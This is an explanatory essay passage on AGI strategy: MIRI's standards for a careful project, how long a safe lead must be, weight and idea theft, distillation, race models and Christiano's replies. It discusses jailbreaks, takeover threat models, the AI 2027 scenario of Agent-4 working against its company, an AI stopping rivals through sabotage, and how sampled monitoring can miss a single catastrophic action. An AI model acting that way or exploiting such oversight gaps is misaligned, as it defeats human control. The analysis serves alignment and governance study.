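Byrnes's argument holds even if training involves nothing like an attacker, because it depends only on an irreversible failure and conditions that developers can't reproduce safely. NASA's programmers don't face intelligent attackers either. According to Arbital, they would still fix a bug that crashed a space probe only when seven planets lined up, because the software isn't supposed to crash at all. Even without an attacker, careful AI developers would lose time inspecting their systems and investigating surprises.

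Careless rivals would remain a danger too, since a safety method helps only if developers use it. Byrnes argued in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that competition and poor coordination would leave a risk of AI takeover even if controlling AI were technically easy.

MIRI's claims about who must lead a project, and when safety work must start, depend more on the comparison with computer security. If developers can find faults by testing and fix them with further training, an ordinary competent team can do the work, outsiders can judge it by its results, and the team can start after building the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Resistance to attack has been harder to add. Byrnes observed in 2026 that, despite years of work, nobody had made a language model that users couldn't jailbreak (trick into breaking its rules). Whether developers can leave alignment until late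 therefore depends on whether an AGI has to be safe only in conditions like those of its training, or also when something is searching for its weaknesses.

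## What kind of organisation would the project have to be?

A leader with security mindset was only one of the things Yudkowsky thought a careful project needed. His 2017 document on adequate projects covers six standards and describes several levels of performance on each. At the lowest level of operational security, for example, random people can't wander through the building, and at the next, "Your little brother cannot steal the IP." Yudkowsky tended to treat everything below the level he called adequate as a failure:

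| Standard | What he counted as adequate |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the board, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may keep a way to erase the AI in case the board tries to release it. |
| Closure | Everyone agrees to keep the project's discoveries secret, and staff learn only what they need to know. |
| Operational security | A major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. The code runs in a guarded room with no outside connection, and all staff pass checks like those for a security clearance. |
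| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff put not harming humanity ahead of ideas that merely seem good to them. In the long run they aim for something like what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader with security mindset can invent new safety measures and has the authority to impose them. The project aims for a minimal aligned AGI. |
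| Resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried. |

A project can't make up for a weakness by merging with a stronger partner. If everyone in one project accepts secrecy but only some people in the other do, the merger produces a secretive group inside an open organisation, which is less than he asked for.

### How a leak would end the lead

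Yudkowsky wanted the project to have strict closure, to protect its ideas, and strict operational security, to protect its code and models from thieves. He wanted both because he expected that, near the end of the project, developers would spend at least a year with an AGI that they couldn't yet trust even with the one task of stopping others from building a dangerous one. During that time, anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, give up transparency for extra capability, run the system at full power and cause a catastrophe.

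He thought catastrophe was certain if the code reached the public, and still very likely if it reached only a few governments or commercial spies. At least one of them would fail to see the need for caution, and each would fear the others.

A leak leaves the careful project with

time left = the smaller of its existing lead and the time a rival needs to build a working system from what leaked

Suppose a project is two years ahead. A rival that steals the finished model can run it almost immediately, so the lead is gone. If the rival learns only the main ideas and needs nine months to write the code and train its own model, the lead shrinks to nine months, which is too short if the dangerous period lasts a year.

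RAND, an American research organisation, explained in 2024 why a model's weights are so valuable to a thief. Training GPT-4 reportedly used $78 million worth of computing power. A thief who had the weights would need only the model's design and enough computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. But the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, so a company can keep them on a few servers and watch for large transfers.

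Ideas are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that ideas exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads. Some of the most important are simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The report lists 44 ways of obtaining such ideas. The experts who took part thought that using spies and exploiting careless employees would be highly effective, even for attackers with few resources. But a stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and engineers.

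According to the same report, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a project two years ahead had kept up that rate of discovery in private, it would have achieved three such halvings, and a rival that learned all its methods would need about an eighth as much computing power as before. Yudkowsky claims that leaked ideas would let outsiders build an unsafe AGI with a tenth of the labour. The two fractions are close, but the first is for computing power, and nobody has measured the saving in labour.

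### MIRI's own secrecy

In 2017, MIRI decided to keep some of its research private for a while. In 2018 it went further and made its work "nondisclosed-by-default", so new results stayed inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit (MIRI 2018).

MIRI thought its research might resemble interval arithmetic, a way of calculating that gives an upper and a lower bound for every result. Interval arithmetic makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it helps careful people without helping careless ones. MIRI accepted that it should share work of this kind as widely as possible. But its research might instead resemble probability theory, which later helped people invent modern machine learning. Since it is hard to tell in advance what an insight will lead to, MIRI preferred to wait before publishing, possibly for a long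 time.

MIRI also kept some research private to help its researchers think. They said they avoided promising lines of thought when they hadn't yet worked out whether the results would be safe to publish. They thought more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. MIRI also wanted to avoid spending time explaining half-finished ideas that few outsiders could use.

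RLHF shows that MIRI was right to worry about alignment research that also improves capabilities. Christiano and colleagues published an early version of the method in 2017. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite RLHF as an example of an idea that would have helped a thief with every later model if it had been stolen before publication. But publication gave every developer an easy way to make its models behave better. If Christiano had kept the method secret, careless companies might have had worse products, and those they did release might have been less safe.

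MIRI had become less committed to secrecy by 2022. In the comments on Yudkowsky's document, Rob Bensinger explained that MIRI was less confident about the best plan and now thought franker discussion would improve the chances of a good outcome. He also reported that Yudkowsky and Soares believed their own alignment research had failed, which he blamed on slow progress, not secrecy. He hoped that hundreds of people would try hundreds of different approaches. Researchers working this way will still waste less effort if they can read each other's results.

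### What companies publish and how well they protect the rest

In the year Yudkowsky wrote his document, Google researchers published the design of the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. Leading American companies have since become much more secretive about how they build their best models. When RAND described GPT-4 in 2024, it took the training cost from a Stanford University report and had only rumours about the amount of training data.

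AI companies publish more about safety than about their best methods. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with published plans for testing their models and reducing the risks as capabilities grow, more than twice as many as a year before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found measures to protect model weights in 11 such policies. Companies also publish alignment research, including OpenAI's work on sparse networks and Anthropic's on automated researchers. MIRI would have wanted roughly this division if it could have been sure which results were safe to share, although companies also have a commercial reason to keep their best methods secret. Other developers are more open. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download in January 2025.

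RAND grades the protection of weights by the strongest attackers that a company could probably stop:

| Security level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs |
| 2 | professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | leading state agencies carrying out standard operations |
| 5 | the most capable states, when the target is a top priority |

The security Yudkowsky considers adequate is close to level 4, since he wanted a major government to need more than a routine effort to break it. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about level 3.

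Higher security levels would change how researchers live and work. To protect ideas at level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest soundproof rooms, no wireless internet, searches on the way out, limits on foreign travel and a ban on AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At level 5, staff could not work on the protected ideas from home and might have to live on site. Experts disagreed about whether this would be worth the lost productivity. A project trying to stay ahead has to account for that loss, because slower research reduces its lead.

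Level 4 also makes it harder to meet Yudkowsky's standard for alignment mindset. To limit the damage a spy can do, the project should give no single insider access to all of its important ideas. But the technical leader needs to understand the whole system well enough to explain why it is safe. The project could make an exception for the leader, who would then be the best person for a foreign agency to recruit, or it could operate without anyone who understands the whole system.

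Governments could help with security, and a company might not reach the highest levels without them. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who worked on both RAND reports, proposes a national effort to reach level 5. Yudkowsky thought that trying to get military-grade protection would probably do more harm than good, because anyone able to provide it could also take over the project, and he didn't expect such people to meet his standards for command or the common good.

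### Theft and unauthorised access

In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied more than two thousand confidential pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. In December 2023, while still employed at Google, he downloaded them to his own computer. By then he had founded an AI company in China and told potential investors that he could build a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

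In August a judge overturned part of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He upheld the convictions for stealing trade secrets but found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing against the remaining convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

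If an unsophisticated thief can take two thousand pages from a technology company as experienced as Google, a professional spy could presumably take more. But the stolen pages concerned chips and the software that coordinates them in a data centre. A buyer would still have had to make the chips and train a model, so the theft would have shortened Google's lead much less than the loss of its best model would.

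By 2024, RAND had counted one or perhaps two cases in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently, and cited leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. In 2023, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker also reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private details of its technology.

The most striking failure of access control came in April 2026, after Anthropic had decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview generally because it was so good at hacking. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that a group of unauthorised users gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. They guessed where to find the model from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had obtained by breaking into a supplier. According to the report, they had not used it for cyberattacks,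 but they still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic said it had no evidence that the intrusion went beyond the contractor's systems or affected its own core systems. Using a model through someone else's account is also very different from having its weights, because the company can cut off access once it discovers the unauthorised use. But during Yudkowsky's dangerous year, even temporary access could be enough if the system would carry out a harmful request.

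### Copying a model by asking it questions

A rival can also learn from a model without breaking into anything, by training its own model on the other's answers. This is called distillation, and the model being copied is usually the stronger one. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

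In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA made broader accusations against six Chinese companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reported that the agencies described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI. The agencies said Moonshot alone had copied from 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

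How much this shortens a lead is unclear. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in April that the copies lacked the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). A developer that relied entirely on copying would also have to wait for each new model to appear. But a follower could use distillation to catch up cheaply and spend its research budget on something else.

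Distillation extracts information through the product that the company sells, so neither closure nor guarded servers would prevent it. A careful project could avoid it by using its best model only internally, but it would lose income that it might need to stay ahead. MIRI's minimal aligned AGI would be easier to protect, since its developers would build it for a few tasks and have no reason to sell access.

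Distillation also gives companies a reason to hide their models' reasoning. The American agencies said the Chinese companies had tried to extract written chains of thought, which are especially useful for training. A company can hide these from customers and still monitor them itself, but then independent researchers can't check them for signs of misbehaviour.

### The case against secrecy

A secret project has fewer people to catch its mistakes. Cryptographers prefer designs that stay secure even if attackers know exactly how they work, such as the password system Coral recommended, and they publish these designs so that others can look for flaws. Yudkowsky wanted AGI developers to learn from computer security but also to hide their designs from nearly everyone who might find flaws. He treated the fields differently because a published password system gives an attacker nothing dangerous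 to build. Even so, the staff of a closed project could easily share a mistaken assumption, and few outsiders would be able to point it out.

RAND gave a related reason for letting outsiders examine a company's security plans, which is that one security team's eccentric view of the threats may have consequences far beyond the company. Outsiders can also assess a company's safety practices more generally. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and credited OpenAI for working with a range of external testers. Reviewers can only grade what they can see. A closed project could admit a few trusted reviewers without publishing anything, but this would give more people access to its secrets.

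Secrecy also makes it harder to control whoever runs the project. Yudkowsky thought that the first aligned AGI would be unable to defend itself against an unrestricted superintelligence, so its operators would have to prevent anyone else from building one. They could veto every major use of AGI, including attempts to extend human intelligence. He thought a bad decision at this point could be permanent. If the operators denied rights to nearly all future minds, he wrote, the result might be much worse than human extinction.

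That is why he included a commitment to the common good. But his standard for command removes some of the usual checks on the people who make that commitment. As Bensinger explained it in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, non-technical leaders must not interfere if the technical leaders decide to delete the code or abandon the project. This guards against a reckless board but not against a technical leader who is wrong, and none of the six standards lets outsiders replace one. Commitments can also change. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026. Some people would say that defence work serves the common good, but the reversals show that companies can drop their commitments.

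In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that developers should probably share their safety methods and be open about their goals. He thought that sharing source code, scientific results and perhaps information about capabilities could be more dangerous in the long run, because it would narrow the gap between competitors just as advanced AI arrived. The winner might then have no time for any safety measure that caused a delay. But openness could also reduce the chance that a small group would keep the benefits of AI for itself.

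Bostrom's distinction supports a compromise in which the project publishes safety methods and keeps capability research secret. This works well for methods that resemble interval arithmetic. RLHF is harder to classify because it both improves safety and adds capability. A project that keeps every such method secret will withhold some of the knowledge that careless developers most need.

### Could any project meet the standards?

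In 2017 Yudkowsky thought DeepMind had the best chance of getting the necessary resources. He guessed that it "might be possible to save the Earth" if DeepMind also put its AGI work in a closed, well-protected group with trustworthy leaders and somehow acquired alignment mindset. He placed OpenAI further behind, even though he thought it did better safety research.

He considered alignment mindset the hardest standard because he could not write down instructions for acquiring it. He believed a project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, though he didn't rule out a project with Christiano in charge of the technical work. This makes the standard very hard for anyone else to apply. A government could test its project's security and read its legal agreements, but to assess alignment mindset it would have to rely on the judgement of two or three people, who did not fully agree with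 each other.

He also imagined a single worldwide project with no rivals, far more researchers and computing power than anyone else, and at least ten extra years for alignment. He advised readers not to try to create one, because he expected it to end up under the wrong leaders and become a more dangerous competitor than any that already existed.

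## What is the lead for, and how long would it have to be?

The worldwide project that Yudkowsky imagined could spend ten extra years on alignment because it had no rivals. A project with rivals has only the time its lead gives it, so how long the lead must be depends on what the project has to finish before a rival catches up.

In MIRI's December 2017 plan, a project with a large lead builds a minimal aligned AGI and uses it to end the present danger. Humanity then has a stable period to work out what future it wants. Ending the danger comes first because MIRI expected people to make catastrophic mistakes if they made irreversible decisions under such pressure.

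MIRI thought several future technologies could end the danger, but expected AGI to arrive before any of them. It thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have an AGI carry out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. This was MIRI's best guess about how a good outcome would happen, if one did, and it thought less likely routes also deserved some effort.

On this account, a project has to do more than align its own system, because the next developer can still build a dangerous one. So the lead has to be long enough for both the safety work and whatever the project does to prevent that.

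### The pivotal act and its critics

Yudkowsky calls the second half a pivotal act, a single use of an early AGI that prevents anyone else from building a catastrophic one. His usual example is a system that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He chose it to show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, and doesn't recommend doing it. A system that powerful could also do enormous harm, so the project can't avoid the hard part of alignment by building something weak.

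Christiano called the idea "misguided" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that aligned AI can reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It can speed up alignment research, show convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up opportunities that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively. Together these can have a large effect even if none of them is decisive.

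Christiano also objected that a company powerful enough to restrict everyone's access to computers could impose anything else it liked, and that existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival. He thought Yudkowsky underestimated how strongly governments would respond and how hard it would be to take over the world covertly. He thought persuading governments to restrict AI by ordinary means would be a historically unusual success, but he gave it much better odds than Yudkowsky gave human survival overall.

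Christiano agreed with Yudkowsky that people would have very little chance of controlling an extremely powerful unaligned AI. His alternative works only if weaker AI systems are useful enough to change the world before the dangerous ones arrive. He expected they would be, because he thought AI would get better at research gradually. In a sudden takeoff, many small uses would not have time to add up.

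*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a pivotal outcome from a single pivotal act. Many institutions could bring about the outcome together without any one of them carrying out a pivotal act. They would have to solve many coordination problems, and the post doesn't claim that they will, but it presents this approach as safer than having one laboratory plan to do everything alone.

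The value of a short lead depends on which side of this dispute is right. If a single act must be finished before a rival catches up, a lead one month too short may be worthless. If many smaller uses of AI reduce the danger, each month of lead helps, and even a project that runs out of time has done some good.

### The lead as an inequality

Let *L* be the lead, counted from the day the careful project reaches a dangerous level of capability to the day a rival does. Let *S* be the extra time the project then needs to make its system safe enough to use, and *A* the time it needs to act on the result. The lead is a safe lead if

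*L* > *S* + *A*

Safety work that the project finished before that day doesn't count towards *S*.

Suppose that acting takes two months. The table compares the time left with three possible values of *S*. The first two are roughly the times OpenAI needed to align GPT-3, with and without earlier work to reuse. The third is one year, the minimum time Yudkowsky expected a project to spend with an AGI it could not yet trust to carry out its task.

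| Lead | Left for safety work | Is 3 months' work possible? | 9 months' work? | 12 months' work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | no | no | no |
| 12 months | 10 months | yes | yes | no |
| 24 months | 22 months | yes | yes | yes |

GPT-3 could not have caused a catastrophe, so aligning an AGI would presumably take longer than the first two figures. A one-year lead is too short in the last column for any value of *A*, because the safety work alone uses up the whole year. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's document, in which he asks for a lead of a year or more in the summary but sets two years as the standard for adequate resources.

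A project also has to guess when its rival will catch up. If the rival is equally likely to do so at any time between 6 and 18 months from now, the average lead is 12 months, but a plan that needs 12 months has only a 50% chance of finishing in time. A plan that needs nine months has a 75% chance, and the project can be certain of finishing only if its plan needs no more than six.

### When a short lead becomes a large one

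All this assumes that research goes at its usual pace. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI increasingly does the research itself. It measures the speedup with a multiplier. A multiplier of 10 means that a company makes as much progress on algorithms in one month as it would in ten months without AI.

In August 2027 of the scenario, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a multiplier of 25. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is two months behind and has a multiplier of 10. If OpenBrain worked at that speed for those two months, it gained 50 months of ordinary progress, so a two-month lead on the calendar is a lead of more than four years in algorithms. (The gap in overall capability is smaller, because computing power doesn't grow any faster than before.)

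If OpenBrain then stopped, DeepCent would need five months to cover the same ground at its own slower speed. In general,

time to catch up = calendar lead × leader's speed ÷ rival's speed

A leader that is also faster can therefore pause for longer than its calendar lead. This calculation assumes that the rival's speed stays constant, but DeepCent would speed up as its own AI improved.

AI can also shorten the safety work. Suppose a job would normally take 12 months, but AI does nine-tenths of it ten times as fast and people do the rest at the usual speed. The AI's part takes about 1.1 months and the people's part 1.2, for a total of 2.3 months if one part must follow the other. A three-month lead would then be enough, with about three weeks left to act on the result. If people had to do half the work, the job would take 6.6 months, and a three-month lead would be much too short.

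### A model of the race

The inequality assumes a fixed amount of safety work, but a project with a rival close behind may decide to do less of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this decision as a game.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *µ*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

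A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, which is then also the most it can expect to gain. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is not worth the risk as long as *s* is no greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses

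*s* = the smaller of Δ/*e* and 1

With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.3 and still win, so the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

More teams make a close race more likely. The average gap between the best team and the second is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it. Setting *µ* to 2 in the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

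| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The paper finds, surprisingly, that the race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. A team that knows nothing about its position has to choose its precautions for an average race. Once teams can see their positions, those that are weak or closely followed take more risks. The paper concludes that keeping capabilities private may help when enmity between teams is high, though secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need.

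However, extra teams can make the race slightly safer when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own strength. With *µ* = 4 and enmity of 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model assumes that precautions slow a team down, so it can't be evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that they do. It also assumes that the first AI determines the outcome, that capabilities are fixed, and that teams choose their precautions once and can't make binding agreements. Every team in the model knows exactly how much risk it is taking and wants to avoid a disaster. Real developers may not believe in the danger, and would then take fewer precautions than the model predicts. The leader in the model also uses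 its whole advantage for safety because the model gives that advantage no other use, whereas a real company might prefer to release a better product.

### Estimates from two months to a decade

The model doesn't include calendar time, so it gives no way to convert a lead of 0.3 into months. People who have estimated how long the lead must be disagree widely, partly because they expect it to achieve different things.

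MIRI referred to a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, when it wrote that a project needed time for safety measures. Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* quotes several speakers. Bostrom wanted the frontrunner to have enough of a lead "to slow down for a few months" during the transition. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested that the leading developers might agree to verify their systems first, even if it took three years.

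Three years is longer than Yudkowsky's estimate, but Hassabis was describing time that developers would gain by agreement, so no developer would need a three-year lead. According to Yudkowsky, Hassabis had also been trying to build a large resource advantage, until Elon Musk's support for OpenAI started an arms race. In June 2026, Hassabis was still worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories, as McDowell (2026) reported for Stanford's business school.

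Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, doesn't treat any particular lead as a requirement. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he says that a plan suits a problem where people will almost certainly fail unless they meet several demanding goals. He thinks the chance of avoiding an AI takeover is significant even if the field of AI safety stops growing and has no surprising successes. A careful project with a lead would improve those odds, as would other measures, but failure wouldn't be certain without one.

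Ryan Greenblatt and *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen have worked out in more detail how a company might use a short lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises their draft for "Plan C", in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to slow down for several months. Their plans for other situations include Plan D, for a safety team that can't persuade its company to slow down.

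Under Plan C, the company keeps improving its AI until it can take over AI research and safety work entirely, and only then pauses. It waits mainly because better AI gets more done in each month of the pause. If AI does safety work at three times the usual speed, a three-month pause produces nine months of work, and at 20 times the usual speed it produces five years of work. But the company has to control an increasingly dangerous system until the pause begins. Greenblatt and Larsen would accept some of that risk to have more time at the end, but they wouldn't delay the pause much longer, because people would then be unable to check the AI's work any faster.

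During the pause, the company uses most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy, then puts it in charge of further AI development. The company must keep some of the lead in reserve, because the AI has to go on building safe successors while competitors are still racing. The AI could share its alignment methods if they aren't too burdensome for competitors to adopt. Otherwise it would have to stay ahead of the competitors, or stop them through regulation or sabotage. The time this takes is *A* in the inequality, and it could be much longer than two months.

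Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect 12 months to be enough for a high degree of safety. They write that the most likely outcome of Plan C is arguably still a takeover by misaligned AI. They recommend the plan as the best use of limited time, and they expect real companies to do something less sensible.

They also describe a case in which the leader can slow down and lose almost none of its lead. If a rival makes most of its progress by stealing the leader's models and methods, it will slow down when the leader does. The lead in the inequality then doesn't run out at a fixed date, so the leader can take extra time at an early stage. This works only while the rival's own research is slow.

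The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows what might happen with much less time. OpenBrain finds evidence that its best AI, Agent-4, is working against it, while its rival DeepCent is two months behind. In October 2027 a joint committee of company and government representatives votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, that reasons in readable English. Agent-4 could speed up AI research by a factor of 70, but Safer-1 does so only by a factor of 20, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead.

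Safer-1 is still misaligned, though people can see what it is thinking. OpenBrain doesn't get an aligned system, Safer-2, until January 2028, about three months after the vote. The safety work therefore takes longer than the original lead, so the project should fail according to the inequality. It survives partly because the US government makes the trailing American companies sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and partly because DeepCent's AI, which DeepCent suspects is misaligned too, causes no catastrophe in the meantime. The sales raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share.

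Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote this ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from that starting point, but they don't recommend it as a plan. It suggests that computing power can make up for a lost lead, but only if catching up doesn't immediately cause a disaster. A project relying on this would be betting that its rival's unsafe system would do no serious harm for several months.

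A later proposal would provide about as much time as Yudkowsky's worldwide project without requiring any developer to have a lead. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a verified agreement between the United States and China that would ban rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research and delay superintelligence until around 2040. Several companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, and they would publish their alignment methods. According to Fortune (2026), AI laboratories have a practical reason to want common rules, because a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals.

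## What did prosaic alignment researchers reply?

A verified agreement would make a lead unnecessary by slowing everybody down, while Christiano hoped to do so by shrinking the delay for aligned projects. In November 2016, three months before Yudkowsky published his estimate of that delay, Christiano wrote that he wanted the field to study prosaic AGI because he thought there was more than a 10% chance that people would build it.

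Christiano asked what would happen if prosaic AGI arrived the next day. Developers would know how to train a system to maximise profit, but not how to make it pursue what its owners wanted. They could handicap their systems enough to stay in control, but anyone who didn't would gain an economic advantage, and a few defectors might quickly overtake an honest majority. The danger would last until somebody finished the alignment research, which could take a long time. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he considered the risk far too high.

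So he accepted much of MIRI's argument, including that careful developers would be in the race MIRI feared if AGI came before the alignment methods did. But he did not accept that AGI had to come first. Between 2016 and 2022 he gave several reasons for thinking that careful developers could keep up, and Yudkowsky answered each.

### Finishing most of the work before AGI

Christiano argued that prosaic alignment was nearly as tractable in 2016 as it would be once AGI existed. He thought access to the system might make researchers several times more efficient, but wouldn't take them from having no idea how to proceed to knowing what to do.

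He also put an upper limit on how much researchers could lose by not knowing the final design. They can work on the most likely design, which gives them a probability *p* of working on the right problem, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most 1/*p* times as productive. If the most likely design has a 25% chance of being the right one, they would be at most four times as productive.

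As with Soares's chains of research, a lead only has to cover the steps still unfinished when AGI is close. Suppose alignment needs 12 years of research that has to be done in sequence, plus a year to adapt the results to a particular system. A project that starts when AGI becomes possible finishes 13 years later. If the field started the research 12 years earlier, the project needs only the last year, and so does any other developer willing to use the methods.

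Yudkowsky agreed that the main shortage was of ideas. In June 2022 he published a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, which began by imagining a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that work. He thought people with that book could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. If a careful project still took 50% longer, as he had estimated, a project that cut corners would need four months, and the careful one would finish only two months later.

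Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could write the book in time. For decades, researchers built neural networks with a complicated function called a sigmoid before they learned that a much simpler one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked far better. They had decades to learn this because a failed network did no harm. With AGI, he argued, the first mistake at a dangerous level of capability kills everyone, so developers would make their first attempt at that level using the equivalent of sigmoids.

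In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano answered that Yudkowsky had conflated two claims. He agreed that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing from earlier experiments and failures. He said researchers already had small-scale models of alignment failures, unanswered theoretical questions, and standards for understanding networks that they could not yet meet. He thought the irreversibility of the critical try made the problem vastly harder for institutions, since nothing forces a company to solve alignment before it goes ahead, but didn't make the science much harder.

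Christiano is right that the two claims are different, and OpenAI's improvement from nine months to three on GPT-3 shows how much time a developer can save by reusing earlier work. But people could judge GPT-3's answers for themselves. Research done in advance also has to be done by somebody before it can shorten the delay, and Christiano wrote in 2022 that relatively few researchers were working effectively on the most important problems and that no existing plan was likely to succeed without a lot of revision.

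### Making aligned training cheap

Even a finished alignment method would be useless in a race if it made AGI ten times as expensive. Christiano wanted to keep the same kinds of network, chips and training algorithm but change what the system learns to do. He hoped researchers could find a way to turn any hard-to-align design into an aligned version with little overhead. If they failed, he expected them to find a particular design and an argument for why nobody could align it, which would also be worth knowing.

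He expected alignment to take extra work, but hoped that this work would be "sublinear", meaning that it would grow more slowly than the work of building the system. If it grew as the square root, for example, a system that took 100 units of work to build would need 10 more for alignment, or 10%. A system that took 10,000 units would need 100 more, or 1%.

His main proposal, iterated amplification, shows where the savings might come from. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI, each of which handles part of it. Developers then train a new AI to give the same answers alone, and copies of the new AI help the person with harder questions. If every question splits into ten and the process goes five levels deep, a person answering from scratch would have to answer 100,000 small questions. With a trained AI from the level below, the person needs only ten answers.

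Developers could save more by checking only a sample of the AI's work. If a check costs ten times as much as the action it covers, checking every action adds 1,000% to the cost of the work, while checking one in a hundred adds 10%. The AI can't tell in advance which actions will be checked if developers choose the sample at random after it has acted.

Sampling works well for faults that recur. If a developer checks a random 1% of an AI's actions and the AI does something wrong a thousand times, the developer will almost certainly check at least one of them. But if a single action can cause an irreversible disaster, there is a 99% chance that the developer won't check it. The developer could instead check every dangerous action before the AI takes it, but this costs more and requires knowing which actions are dangerous.

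Yudkowsky thought Christiano's scheme needed far too many resources to win a race. In 2021 he said that such complicated schemes had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He also doubted that the parts needing few extra resources were safe. People who rate an AI's answers make systematic mistakes, and an AI trained on their ratings can learn to exploit those mistakes instead of doing what the raters want. Christiano accepted that no fixed score was safe for an arbitrarily intelligent AI to optimise as hard as it could. He was most hopeful about methods in which the judge becomes more capable along with the system it judges.

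That requirement makes a low alignment tax harder to achieve, because judging takes more resources with each generation of models. Nobody has shown that those resources grow sublinearly for an AGI. RLHF needed few resources, but it relied on human judges who could understand the answers.

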